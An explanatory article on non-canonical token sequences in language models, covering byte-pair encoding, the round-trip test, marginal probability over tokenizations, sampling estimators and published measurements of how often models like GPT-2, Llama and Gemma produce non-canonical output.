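# Non-canonical token sequences in language model output and their causes

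## Tokenizers, canonical sequences and training data

Large language models read and write text as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as words, parts of words or sometimes single bytes. A tokenizer converts text into tokens before it reaches the model. It always produces the same sequence for the same text, which researchers call the canonical sequence, but other sequences from the same vocabulary usually spell that text too. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the word "Tokens" as an example. The tokenizer of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, splits it into Tok|ens, where the bar marks the border between two tokens, but the non-canonical sequence Tok|en|s spells the same word. Ordinary pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, uses only canonical sequences, but models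 still sometimes write non-canonical ones.

### How byte-pair encoding splits a word

The most common tokenizer is byte-pair encoding (BPE). Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a data compression method, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it for machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Neural translation systems of the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce a word outside it. A system whose vocabulary contains pieces of words can combine them to form new words.

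BPE builds its vocabulary from a body of text cut into single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring pieces, joins the most frequent pair into a new piece wherever that pair occurs, and repeats. Each round adds one token to the vocabulary and one merge rule to the end of a list. The developers decide in advance how many rounds to run.

The order of the list matters later, when the tokenizer has to encode some new text. It again starts from single characters. At each step it looks for the rule nearest the top of the list that fits a pair of neighbours, applies it, and carries on until no rule fits. Real lists are long (Sennrich and colleagues used 59,500 merges for one of their vocabularies), but an invented list of four is enough to show the procedure:

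1. l + e → le
2. a + b → ab
3. ab + le → able
4. t + a → ta

With this list, the word "table" goes through the following steps.

| Stage | Tokens | Merges that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | t a b l e | 1, 2, 4 |
| After merge 1 | t a b le | 2, 4 |
| After merge 2 | t ab le | 3 |
| After merge 3 | t able | none |

The result is t\|able. Merge 4 could have applied at the start, but merge 2 is higher in the list, so the encoder applied it first and used the "a". The token "ta" is still in the vocabulary, and the encoder will use it for other words.

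The same procedure also handles words that were not in the tokenizer's training data. In a toy example, Sennrich and colleagues learn merges from the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". These merges turn the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er", with an end-of-word marker.

### Encoder, decoder and the round-trip test

A tokenizer consists of two functions. The encoder maps a text to a token sequence, as above. The decoder, which is much simpler, maps a token sequence to a text by looking up the characters of each token and joining them.

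Encoding a text and then decoding the result always gives back the original text, but decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result can give a different sequence. For example, the decoder turns the toy-vocabulary sequence ta|b|le into "table", which the encoder turns into t|able. The round-trip test decodes a sequence, encodes the resulting text and compares the new sequence with the original. The original is canonical if the two match and non-canonical otherwise. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) write τ for the encoder and κ for the decoder. In their notation, κ(τ(σ)) = σ holds for every text σ, while τ(κ(δ)) = δ holds only for canonical token sequences δ.

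They also list examples of decoding token sequences to text and encoding the text again with the tokenizer of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The sequence t|he becomes the single token "the", and tha|n|ks becomes "thanks". In these two examples, the encoder replaces smaller tokens with larger ones.

But Th|ing is re-encoded as T|hing. A tokenizer that always took the longest available token from the left would not start with "T" here, since "Th" is in the vocabulary. Similarly, the two tokens Th|inging are re-encoded as three, T|hing|ing. So BPE doesn't always take the longest match or find the shortest sequence. As with "ta" in "table", some merge that uses the "h" ranks higher in GPT-2's list than the merge that would make "Th". "inging" can't form because its first "ing" has already been merged into "hing".

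WordPiece scans text from left to right, outputs the longest token that matches at the current position, and moves forward by that token's length (Singh, Mody and colleagues, 2026, *Joint Optimization for Greedy Longest-match Tokenization*). With the toy vocabulary, this would turn "table" into ta|b|le, which BPE would not produce. A third method, Unigram, gives each token a probability and picks the sequence whose token probabilities have the highest product. The canonical sequence therefore depends on the encoding method as well as the vocabulary. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) makes this point by defining a tokenizer as a vocabulary together with an encoding function.

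### How many sequences spell one text

The number of possible tokenizations grows very quickly with the length of the text. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and a tokenization either cuts or doesn't cut at each one. If every substring were a token, every pattern of cuts would be allowed, giving 2^(n−1) tokenizations. "Table" has four gaps, so it would have 16 tokenizations. Singh and colleagues sort these by the number of pieces: one has a single piece, four have two, six have three, four have four, and one has five.

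Real vocabularies don't contain every substring, so 2^(n−1) is an upper bound on the number of tokenizations. The toy vocabulary above allows seven tokenizations of "table". *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (2026) uses the word "dog" with the tokens d, o, g, do and og. These allow three of the four conceivable splits, because "dog" itself is not in the vocabulary.

The upper limit is still a fair guide to how quickly the number of tokenizations grows. Geh and colleagues counted 52 tokenizations of "Tokens" under the Llama 2 vocabulary. This exceeds the limit of 32 for six characters, presumably because the tokenizer puts a space mark in front of the word and so works with seven. For the abstract of their paper, they found more than 10^267. That is too many to list, but they are easy to count using a graph with a point for each position in the text and an arrow for each possible token,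 running from where the token starts to where it ends. Every path from the first point to the last is a tokenization, and a computer can count the paths without tracing each one.

Many modern tokenizers start from bytes rather than characters, so for them n is the number of bytes. UTF-8, the standard text encoding on the internet, uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters. A word in another script can therefore have a higher ceiling than an English word with the same number of characters.

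### Pre-tokenization

Before BPE encodes a text, a step called pre-tokenization usually cuts it into chunks using hand-written rules, for instance at spaces and punctuation. BPE then encodes each chunk separately. No merge can cross the border between two chunks, so these rules also help determine which sequence is canonical.

The rules that split text into chunks before encoding can make the tokens for a string depend on what follows it. Vieira and colleagues give an example with line breaks in GPT-2. If a text consists of "Hi," and two line breaks, the encoder produces one token for both breaks. If the letter "I" follows, the rules put each line break in its own chunk, and the encoder produces two tokens. The same pair of line-break tokens therefore fails the round-trip test in the first text and passes it in the second.

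Another of their examples looks like a bug. GPT-2's rules are supposed to split off the possessive 's, as they do in "OpenAI's system", but in "OpenAI Inc.'s system" they group the apostrophe with the full stop and leave the "s" by itself. That split is still canonical, because "canonical" only means that the encoder produces it, not that it is grammatical or sensible.

### Learning to predict the next token

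To train a model, developers run the encoder over the training text and store the resulting tokens. The model's task is to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

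Suppose a model with the toy vocabulary is given the token "t", and consider only three possible continuations. The model gives "able" a score of 5, "e" a score of 2 and "a" a score of −3. The exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 7.4 and 0.05, so the probabilities are about 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the text. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is about 0.05 if the next token is "able" and about 8 if it is "a". Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over a great many such positions.

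The third continuation contains the pair t|a, which never appears in a finished encoding from the toy tokenizer, because merge 4 would have joined "t" and "a" unless an earlier merge had already used the "a". Since no training text contains this pair, lowering the score for "a" after "t" always reduces the loss. Training can make that score very low, but the probability can't reach zero because $e^z$ is positive for every finite score $z$.

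The same is true of tokens that rarely appear anywhere. Sennrich and colleagues mention "safeguar", which BPE created as an intermediate step towards "safeguard". In their training text, a later merge always absorbed it. If a model's vocabulary includes such a token, softmax still gives it some probability at every step.

### Writing text one token at a time

Text generation starts with a prompt, which the encoder turns into tokens. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the sequence. These steps repeat until the software draws a special token that marks the end. The decoder then turns the tokens into text. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities the model computed for each token drawn.

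The encoder plays no part in this loop after it tokenizes the prompt. Plain sampling doesn't check whether the encoder could have produced the growing sequence. If the toy model samples "a" after "t", then "b" and "le", the user reads "table" and sees nothing unusual.

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with more than zero probability. For ordinary pretraining text, the support contains only canonical sequences. This does not hold for some later training stages, or for models whose developers vary the tokenization on purpose. For a model with a softmax, the support contains every token sequence, and most of these are non-canonical. Vieira and colleagues point out that the canonical share of all token sequences up to a given length shrinks exponentially as that length grows.

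Explanations of the mismatch differ in emphasis. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, attribute it to finite training data, which can leave the model with a different support from the true distribution. Vieira and colleagues attribute it to the architecture and the limits of training, and they stress that non-canonical sequences would be absent from a training corpus of any size. More text of the same kind would add cases of "t" followed by other tokens, but never t|a.

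Softmax explains why a non-canonical sequence is possible, but not how likely one is. When Geh and colleagues let models generate freely, a sizable percentage of the sequences were non-canonical. A model trained on an enormous amount of canonical text might instead be expected to give such sequences probabilities above zero but too small for anyone to see one in practice.

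## What scoring studies find about other tokenizations

One way to find out how much probability a model gives to non-canonical sequences is to take a text that already exists and score its different tokenizations, which means computing the probability that the model gives to each. The sum of these scores over all tokenizations of a text is the text's marginal probability:

$$p(\sigma) = \sum_{\delta:\ \kappa(\delta)=\sigma} p(\delta)$$

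Here σ is the text, and the sum runs over every token sequence δ that decodes to it. The canonical share, p(τ(σ)) / p(σ), is the fraction of this sum that comes from the canonical sequence τ(σ). It is defined for a particular text, unlike the canonicality rate, which is the probability that a sequence sampled freely from the model is canonical.

Researchers who report how well a model predicts a text usually use the probability of the canonical sequence alone instead of summing over all tokenizations. This makes little difference when the canonical sequence has close to 100% of the probability, as Geh and colleagues found for the word "Tokens". But they also found words for which its share is much lower. Gemma, a small open model that Google released in 2024, assigned 47% of the probability of "tongueless" to the canonical tong|uel|ess and 52% to tongue|less, which splits the word into its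 root and suffix.

### Why the exact sum is out of reach

Even with a huge number of tokenizations, a computer could add up their probabilities with the same kind of graph that it uses to count them if each token's probability depended only on the token before it. In a large language model, it depends on all the tokens so far. Two paths that reach the same point in the text through different tokens can get different probabilities for everything that follows, so the computer can't merge them.

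Geh and colleagues proved that computing the marginal probability is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical puzzle with many true-or-false variables. Nobody knows a fast method for that. They turn such a puzzle into a text that starts with "abc" repeated once for each variable. The vocabulary allows only two ways to split each "abc", with a|bc standing for true and ab|c for false. A row of d's follows, one for each condition in the puzzle. They then define a hypothetical model that gives each "d" a probability near one if the earlier splits meet its condition, and a tiny probability otherwise. Each solution adds almost the same known amount to the marginal probability, and all other combinations of splits add almost nothing. Anyone who could compute the marginal could therefore calculate the number of solutions.

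The proof covers the worst case and assumes that language models can represent any such pattern of probabilities. It doesn't rule out a shortcut for a real model and ordinary English, but the studies below don't have one. Geh and colleagues also proved that deciding whether any tokenization of a text has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete, so finding the most likely one is hard too. They ran a search for the most likely tokenization of a sentence as they lengthened it word by word. The search returned the canonical sequence each time, but its running time grew exponentially.

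### Estimating the sum from samples

Researchers estimate the sum instead. The simplest method would be to let the model write freely and count how often it produces the text, but most sentences would practically never come up. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing from a second distribution q, called the proposal, which only produces tokenizations of the text in question. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(δ) changes nothing:

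$$p(\sigma) = \sum_{\delta} q(\delta)\,\frac{p(\delta)}{q(\delta)} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(\delta_i)}{q(\delta_i)}$$

The middle expression is the average of the ratio p/q when δ is drawn from q, so the average ratio over N draws estimates it. Dividing by q corrects for the proposal drawing some tokenizations more often than others. The method requires that q can produce every tokenization to which the model gives nonzero probability.

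The ideal proposal would draw each tokenization in proportion to its probability under the model. Every ratio would then equal p(σ), so a single draw would be enough. But building this proposal requires the sum that researchers want to estimate.

Geh and colleagues used a proposal that masks tokens. At each step, it sets the model's next-token probability to zero for every token that doesn't match the next characters of the text, rescales the rest to sum to one, and draws a token. They credit the idea to *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023), whose version works on whole words.

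This example uses the word "dog" again, with the tokens d, o, g, do and og. It assumes that do|g is canonical, and its probabilities are invented. For the first token, the model gives "do" a probability of 0.20 and "d" 0.01, and the remaining 0.79 goes to tokens that don't fit the text. After "do", it gives "g" 0.30. After "d", it gives "og" 0.40 and "o" 0.10, and after d|o it gives "g" 0.50.

| Tokenization | Model probability p | Proposal probability q | Ratio p/q |
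|---|---|---|---|
| do\|g | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0600 | 0.952 | 0.0630 |
| d\|og | 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0040 | 0.038 | 0.1050 |
| d\|o\|g | 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.0525 |

The marginal probability is 0.0645, and the canonical tokenization accounts for 93% of it. The proposal first chooses only between "do" and "d", so it draws "do" with probability 0.20 / 0.21, or 95%. After "do", the only token that fits is "g".

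A researcher who can't compute the exact sum can estimate it by drawing ten tokenizations. If nine draws give do|g and one gives d|og, the estimate is 0.0672, slightly too high. There is a 61% chance that all ten give do|g, and then the estimate is 0.0630, slightly too low. Over many repetitions the errors cancel out.

### Probability that the samples miss

The errors in this example are small, but changing one number makes them large. Suppose the probability of "g" after "do" is 0.001 instead of 0.30. The probability of do|g falls to 0.0002, the marginal to 0.0047, and the canonical share to about 4%. The proposal doesn't change, because it looks only one token ahead, so it still starts with "do" 95% of the time. There is therefore a 61% chance that all ten draws give do|g. In that case, the estimate is 0.00021, about 22 times too low, and the canonical share appears to be 95%. Because all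 ten draws agree, they would show no sign of the error.

Low estimates of the non-canonical part therefore need care. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, checked how often masking underestimates the true sum with real models. They compared its estimates with an easily computed lower bound, the total probability of any set of different tokenizations of the text. This total can't exceed the true sum because it counts each tokenization only once.

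The method for choosing the set relies on the observation that much of the non-canonical probability is on sequences that are almost canonical, for example with one token split in two. The sampler first lists every sequence that differs from the canonical one by a single such split. It then draws other sequences at random, without repeats, up to a maximum length in tokens. The limit is there because most tokenizations of a text consist of many tiny pieces, and these tend to have very low probabilities.

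A masked proposal runs the model once for every token it draws. The new sampler picks sequences without the model, then uses the model to score each complete sequence in one pass, which made it between 1.4 and 36.5 times faster in the paper's question-answering tests.

With 1,000 samples for each method, the masked estimate fell below the lower bound in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Both the estimate and the bound left out the canonical sequence, so the shortfall concerns only the non-canonical part of the sum. Pohl and colleagues report how often the masked estimate was too low but not by how much. An unbiased estimate can be too low in most cases, as the "dog" example shows, but 1,000 samples were evidently not enough here. Pohl and colleagues also ranked tokenizations by their probability under the model and under the masked proposal, and the two rankings agreed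 only moderately, with average correlations between 0.58 and 0.80.

*zip2zip++* (2026) computes a narrower sum exactly for models that use "hypertokens", each of which stands for a run of ordinary tokens. For each hypertoken in a text, the method adds up the probabilities of all sequences that expand to the same ordinary tokens. This requires one extra pass through the model and takes 1.6 times as much computation as standard scoring. The result is not the full marginal probability, because the method assumes that everything before the hypertoken is canonical and leaves out other ways to split an ordinary token.

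### How large the gap is

The earliest of these studies, Cao and Rimell's *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021), is now mainly of historical interest. Cao and Rimell trained two Transformer-XL models (a 2019 design), one English and one German, on news articles from before October 2017. The tokenizer was Unigram, so its token probabilities could also serve as the proposal distribution for sampling tokenizations. They sampled 128 tokenizations of each document, usually with 500 documents per collection.

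Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. On English news, counting the other tokenizations lowered the perplexity only from 22.62 to 22.56. On abstracts of scientific papers, which are much less like the training data, it fell from 179.20 to 175.87, or 1.9%.

Some of their other estimates can't be the true marginal. The marginal includes the canonical sequence, so it can't be smaller than the canonical probability, and its perplexity can't be higher than the canonical perplexity. But plain sampling raised perplexity from 194 to 207 on German web pages, because the samples missed important sequences. Cao and Rimell got better results by always including the canonical sequence, or by scoring the 128 tokenizations that the tokenizer ranked highest. On the scientific abstracts,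 only about five of those 128 contributed much to the sum.

They also found that the model was very sensitive to changes in tokenization within a document. On news from the training data, the average loss was 3.9 when a word first appeared. It fell to 2.6 when the word reappeared with the same tokenization, but rose to 17.0 when the tokenization was different. Sequences that switch between tokenizations of a word therefore add very little to the sum, although there are a great many of them.

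Since most models use BPE, which gives tokens no probabilities, Chirkova and colleagues needed a proposal that works with any tokenizer. Theirs goes through the text one word at a time, lists the word's tokenizations (up to 128), scores each with the model, and draws one in proportion to the scores. Each draw therefore takes more of the upcoming text into account than drawing a single token would. In the "dog" example, where the text is one word, this proposal would find the exact marginal with a single draw, even with the changed number.

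The study tested two models that are small by today's standards: the smallest GPT-2 and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022. It drew 30 tokenizations of each text, with texts up to 800 tokens long. In most cases, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the text's probability) improved by less than 0.5%. With GPT-2, it improved by as much as 1.6% on tweets and 2.0% on transcribed speeches.

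To check the method, they computed the exact marginal for seven short sentences. For "runspiration from quotes", where the gap was largest, the estimate was very close to the exact value. For three sentences, the proposal drew only the canonical sequence, but the other sequences had very little total probability. For "snowboarding is cool", the estimate was lower than the canonical probability alone, which is again impossible for the true value. They write that this almost never happens with long texts.

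The gap comes mostly from a few words. For 90% of words in the Wikipedia text, including "larger" and "resemble", the proposal gave the canonical tokenization a probability above 99.9%. The probability was below 50% for only 0.7% of words, such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic". In tweets, the proposal drew non-canonical tokenizations for 7.5% of rare words and 2.2% of common ones.

Chirkova and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the model saw such words in training, which fits the explanation based on finite data. But rare words also consist of more tokens, and we can't separate the two effects using these figures. The results across languages are also mixed. With BLOOM, the gap was 1.3% for Basque and 1.0% for Urdu, the two languages in the test with the least training data. But it was larger for Chinese (0.46%), which had the most, than for French (0.10%).

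### Small gaps add up over a long text

A gap of 0.5% refers to the logarithm of the probability, so it does not mean that 99.5% of the probability is on the canonical sequence. The gap in log probability grows with every word, so the canonical sequence's share shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer.

For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, Chirkova and colleagues report a gap of 0.005 bits per character, which adds up to 5 bits over 1,000 characters. The marginal probability is then 2^5 = 32 times the canonical probability, so the canonical share is about 3%. The last column of this table applies the same arithmetic to other texts (Chirkova and colleagues don't report these shares).

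| Model and text | Gap, bits per character | Gap, % of log-likelihood | Implied canonical share, 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, French | 0.0008 | 0.10% | 57% |
| GPT-2, news | 0.0028 | 0.30% | 14% |
| BLOOM, Python code | 0.0029 | 0.56% | 13% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.0050 | 0.45% | 3% |
| BLOOM, Urdu | 0.0088 | 1.00% | 0.2% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 0.0163 | 1.31% | about 1 in 80,000 |

These shares come from averages, and individual texts will differ a lot depending on how many unusual words they contain. But the word counts support the same conclusion. If 0.7% of words have a canonical probability below one half, a 500-word text contains three or four of them, and multiplying their probabilities would alone bring the canonical share down to roughly 10% or less.

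By the same arithmetic, the 1.9% perplexity gap on Cao and Rimell's scientific abstracts implies a canonical share of about 6% for a 150-word abstract.

Someone comparing how well two models predict English news can usually ignore the other tokenizations, because a 0.3% difference will rarely change the ranking. Even so, for a page of text, most of the probability may lie on non-canonical sequences. Geh and colleagues found that the marginal was practically equal to the canonical probability, but they tested strings from a set of short science questions, which are too short for the gap to grow much. They also relied on the masked proposal, which can miss probability.

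### A passage with a canonical share of 2.7%

The canonical share can also be very low for a short text. Vieira and colleagues used GPT-2 to score about 170 characters from the start of a Wikipedia article about the actor Robert Boulter, taken from the WikiText collection. Among the sequences they listed, the canonical one ranked fourth, with only 2.7% of the probability. Its true share is presumably even lower, since they listed only some of the possible sequences.

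The sequences in their list split most words in the same way. They differ mainly in how they divide the line breaks around the title and how they handle the space before "@-@", WikiText's notation for a hyphen. One also splits "starring" into star|ring. Most of the missing probability is therefore in layout and markup, which may have been rare in GPT-2's training data because it left out Wikipedia. Line breaks are also especially difficult because GPT-2 computes the probabilities of their tokens before it reaches the text that determines which ones are canonical.

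Vieira and colleagues write that models often give a non-canonical sequence more probability than the canonical one, but don't count how often. The canonical sequence ranks first in another of their examples, "Hello, world". The Boulter passage is unusual even for WikiText. Its 2.7% share over 170 characters is a gap of about 0.03 bits per character, six times the average that Chirkova and colleagues measured for GPT-2 on WikiText.

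Geh and colleagues report the most extreme case, the made-up word "Hypnopaturist". The canonical Hyp|nop|atu|rist had 0.04% of the probability, while Hyp|no|patu|rist had 99.5%. They found this word and "tongueless" by looking through non-canonical sequences that models had generated, so a low canonical share was to be expected for both. The two words therefore don't indicate how low the share usually is.

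### Does adding up tokenizations improve answers?

If non-canonical sequences contain useful information, counting them might help a model answer questions. On multiple-choice benchmarks, researchers often treat the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Geh and colleagues replaced each answer's canonical probability with an estimate of its marginal probability. They tested Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Gemma with 2 billion, and Mamba, which has a different architecture and only 130 million parameters. They used 1,000 questions each from HellaSwag (how a described scene continues), SocialIQA (social situations), and OpenBookQA (elementary science).

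They tuned the number of samples on a separate set of questions, trying every number from 1 to 256 and keeping the one that gave the highest accuracy.

| Benchmark | Model | Canonical accuracy | Accuracy with estimated marginal | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama 2 | 59.6% | 60.4% | 41 |
| HellaSwag | Gemma | 54.7% | 55.8% | 256 |
| HellaSwag | Mamba | 32.4% | 31.6% | 256 |
| SocialIQA | Llama 2 | 44.1% | 45.4% | 238 |
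| SocialIQA | Gemma | 48.7% | 48.9% | 140 |
| SocialIQA | Mamba | 39.1% | 40.9% | 256 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 2 | 30.8% | 33.1% | 7 |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma | 30.2% | 31.0% | 163 |
| OpenBookQA | Mamba | 16.6% | 22.3% | 1 |

Accuracy went up in eight of nine cases, but most of the gains were small. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Comparing two methods on the same questions is more precise, but gains of 0.2 or 0.8 points could easily be due to chance.

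The largest gain, 5.7 points for Mamba on OpenBookQA, is also the least convincing. It came from a single sample per answer, which is too few to approximate a sum over tokenizations. Mamba's canonical score was also only 16.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A single sample gives a noisy estimate, and adding random noise to the scores of a model that does worse than guessing would move its accuracy towards 25%.

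The gains also can't come from the true marginal probability. Geh and colleagues report that the estimates approach the canonical probability as the number of samples grows, and that the improvement appears before the estimates converge. They conclude that the useful signal is in a mixture of canonical and non-canonical sequences. To test this, they scored the answers separately by canonical and by non-canonical probability and combined the two scores with an adjustable weight α, which ranges from 0 (only non-canonical sequences count) to 1 (only the canonical sequence counts).

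In three of the nine cases, the best weight for the canonical sequence was zero or nearly zero. For Llama 2 on OpenBookQA it was 0.02, and accuracy rose from 30.8% to 34.0%. For Mamba it was zero on both SocialIQA and OpenBookQA, and accuracy rose by 0.7 and 1.0 points respectively. At least for these weak models, the non-canonical sequences can rank the answers about as well as the canonical one. They must therefore contain some information about which answer is right.

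That isn't very surprising, because a sequence with one split token is otherwise identical to the canonical one. It is less clear whether the other sequences contain anything that the canonical one lacks. An average of several imperfect scores is often better than any one of them because some of the errors cancel out. Averaging over reworded versions of the question might help for the same reason, without involving tokenization. Geh and colleagues didn't compare averaging over tokenizations with another kind of averaging, so their experiments can't distinguish new information from the effect of averaging.

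Later results on stronger models are much less favourable. Pohl and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models and three from Gemma 3, which Google released in 2025, on 250 questions each from OpenBookQA, the medical benchmark MedMCQA and the science benchmark ARC. They scored the answers by their non-canonical sequences alone. The canonical sequence did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were both Llama 2 models on MedMCQA, where the larger one improved from 36.6% to as much as 40.7%, and the smallest Gemma model on OpenBookQA.

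For the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, accuracy on the ARC questions was 93.4% with canonical sequences, 81.1% with non-canonical sequences from the new sampler, and 52.8% with non-canonical sequences from the masked proposal. Both non-canonical methods were estimating the same sum, so the 28-point difference between them is due entirely to the choice of samples. That difference is far larger than any of the gains that Geh and colleagues reported.

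## What sampling studies find about generated text

To measure how often a model produces non-canonical sequences in its own text, researchers have it generate text, keep the sampled tokens, and run the round-trip test on them. The scoring studies don't show this because they used existing texts.

### Canonical outputs become rarer with length

Geh and colleagues (2024) sampled text from Llama 2, Gemma and Mamba and measured how many outputs were canonical. They gave the models no prompt, so an output could be any kind of document. The percentage of canonical outputs fell as the outputs got longer. Their plot covers lengths up to 128 tokens on a scale from 100% down to 60%, so most outputs of all three models were still canonical at that length. Non-canonical sequences were especially common in output that wasn't English, such as code and Unicode characters.

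The percentage of canonical outputs would fall with length even if a model's error rate stayed the same, because one non-canonical pair of tokens makes the whole output non-canonical, and with pure BPE no later token can repair it. If the probability of an error is e at every step, the share of outputs that are still canonical after n tokens is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one step in 250, that share is 60% after 128 tokens, 13% after 512 and under 2% after 1,024. If the curves stayed above 60%, these models made errors at no more than about 0.4% of steps on average.

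Even if almost every step is canonical, many complete outputs may not be. Chatzi and colleagues cite Geh and colleagues for the statement that models generate mostly canonical sequences, and use it to argue that tokens that would break canonicality usually have low probability at any one step. This is compatible with the share of canonical outputs falling as outputs get longer.

*Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, an informal research agenda posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, has similar curves for newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Without a prompt, the percentage of canonical outputs again falls with length, faster for some models than for others. With a prompt, the decline starts much later, at around 512 tokens. One likely reason is that a prompt sets the language and subject, while unprompted output can include code or unusual scripts, where errors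 are more common.

### How to estimate the canonicality rate

The simplest way to estimate the canonicality rate, Z, is to generate many outputs and count the canonical ones. Vieira and colleagues use a form of importance sampling, which is more precise.

They generate text while masking every token that would make the sequence non-canonical, and at each step they record how much probability the remaining tokens had before rescaling. Suppose the allowed tokens have 99% of the probability at the first step and 90% at the second. The weight of this two-step output is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891. Z is the average weight:

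$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \ell}\left[w(\delta)\right], \qquad w(\delta) = \prod_t k_t$$

Here ℓ is the model with the forbidden tokens removed, and $k_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t before rescaling. Rescaling divides each allowed token's probability by $k_t$. Multiplying by the weight undoes this, so ℓ(δ)·w(δ) is the original model's probability for the canonical sequence δ. The sum of these products over all canonical sequences is both Z and the average weight under ℓ.

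No weight can exceed 1, which is less than four times the average weight even if Z is as low as 0.27. The estimate therefore can't be spoiled by rare draws with very large ratios, as masked estimates of a marginal probability can. The weights also can't vary more than yes-or-no results with the same average, so the estimate is at least as precise as a count from the same number of outputs. Vieira and colleagues used 2,000 samples for each model.

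### From bits to rates

Some sampling studies report their results as changes in log-loss, the average number of bits a model needs to encode a text (fewer bits mean a higher probability). If only canonical outputs are allowed and their relative probabilities stay the same, each one's probability is divided by Z, the probability that the unrestricted model produces a canonical output. The log-loss of every canonical text therefore falls by −log₂ Z bits, so Z can be calculated from the drop as 2^(−drop).

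For GPT-2 small, the log-loss on news sentences from the Penn Treebank falls from 201.0 to 199.1 bits. This 1.9-bit drop gives a Z of about 0.27. The table lists Z for all six models in the study, calculated the same way.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, bits per text | Implied Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 1.9 to 2.0 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 1.2 | 0.44 |
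| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 1.4 | 0.38 |

The gap should be the same for every collection of texts. Two of the gaps differ slightly between the Penn Treebank and WikiText, which is consistent with rounding to a tenth of a bit. Rounding also makes the rates uncertain by a few hundredths.

Even Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the highest rate of canonical outputs, would write a non-canonical sequence in almost half of its outputs. Llama 3.1 8B would do so in more than 60%. These figures are for unprompted text, and the LessWrong curves suggest that prompted outputs of moderate length are canonical more often.

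The GPT-2 rates are also too high, because Vieira and colleagues limited these models to 1,024 tokens. They set the limit because the models "tend to ramble", and they expect the rates would be much lower without it. The GPT-2 rows therefore aren't directly comparable with the Llama rows.

### Errors in the canonicality test

To forbid tokens that would make the sequence non-canonical, the software has to check the candidates at every step. Re-encoding the whole text for each candidate would be slow. Vieira and colleagues proved that a BPE sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical, so their test checks only the pair formed by the last token and the candidate.

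The test checks whether BPE would have merged across the border between the two tokens before applying the merges that built them. In the toy vocabulary, ta|b fails because the merge of "a" and "b" ranks above the merge of "t" and "a". The sequence ta|b|le is therefore non-canonical, although its other pair, b|le, passes.

The proof covers only BPE, but GPT-2 and Llama also use pre-tokenization. Two tokens that BPE would merge can still be canonical if pre-tokenization puts them in separate chunks, as can happen at line breaks in GPT-2. A test based only on the two tokens can't detect whether they are in separate chunks.

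To reduce wrong rejections, Vieira and colleagues ran the test on canonical texts, collected the pairs it rejected, and allowed those pairs everywhere. The test now also accepts these pairs in places where the encoder would join them, which makes Z look too high, whereas wrong rejections make it look too low. Vieira and colleagues describe the exceptions as rare but don't report how much they affect Z.

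### Why the Llama curve levels off

Vieira and colleagues also estimated how the logarithm of Z changes with the maximum length of the output. If the probability of error were constant at each step, the logarithm would fall linearly. It was still falling at the longest lengths they tested for the GPT-2 models, but levelled off after about 256 tokens for the Llama models.

For GPT-2 small, a loss of 1.9 bits over 1,024 tokens would correspond to an error at about one step in 800. Llama 3.1 8B lost most of its 1.4 bits in the first 256 tokens, which would correspond to an error at about one step in 260. At that pace, the share of canonical outputs would have fallen to 2% by 1,024 tokens, but it stayed near 38%. Llama's results therefore don't fit a constant error rate per token in outputs that keep going.

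This may be because many of Llama's outputs have ended by then and can no longer become non-canonical, rather than because Llama gets better at producing canonical tokens as it writes. The contrast with GPT-2, which produces very long outputs, makes this explanation plausible.

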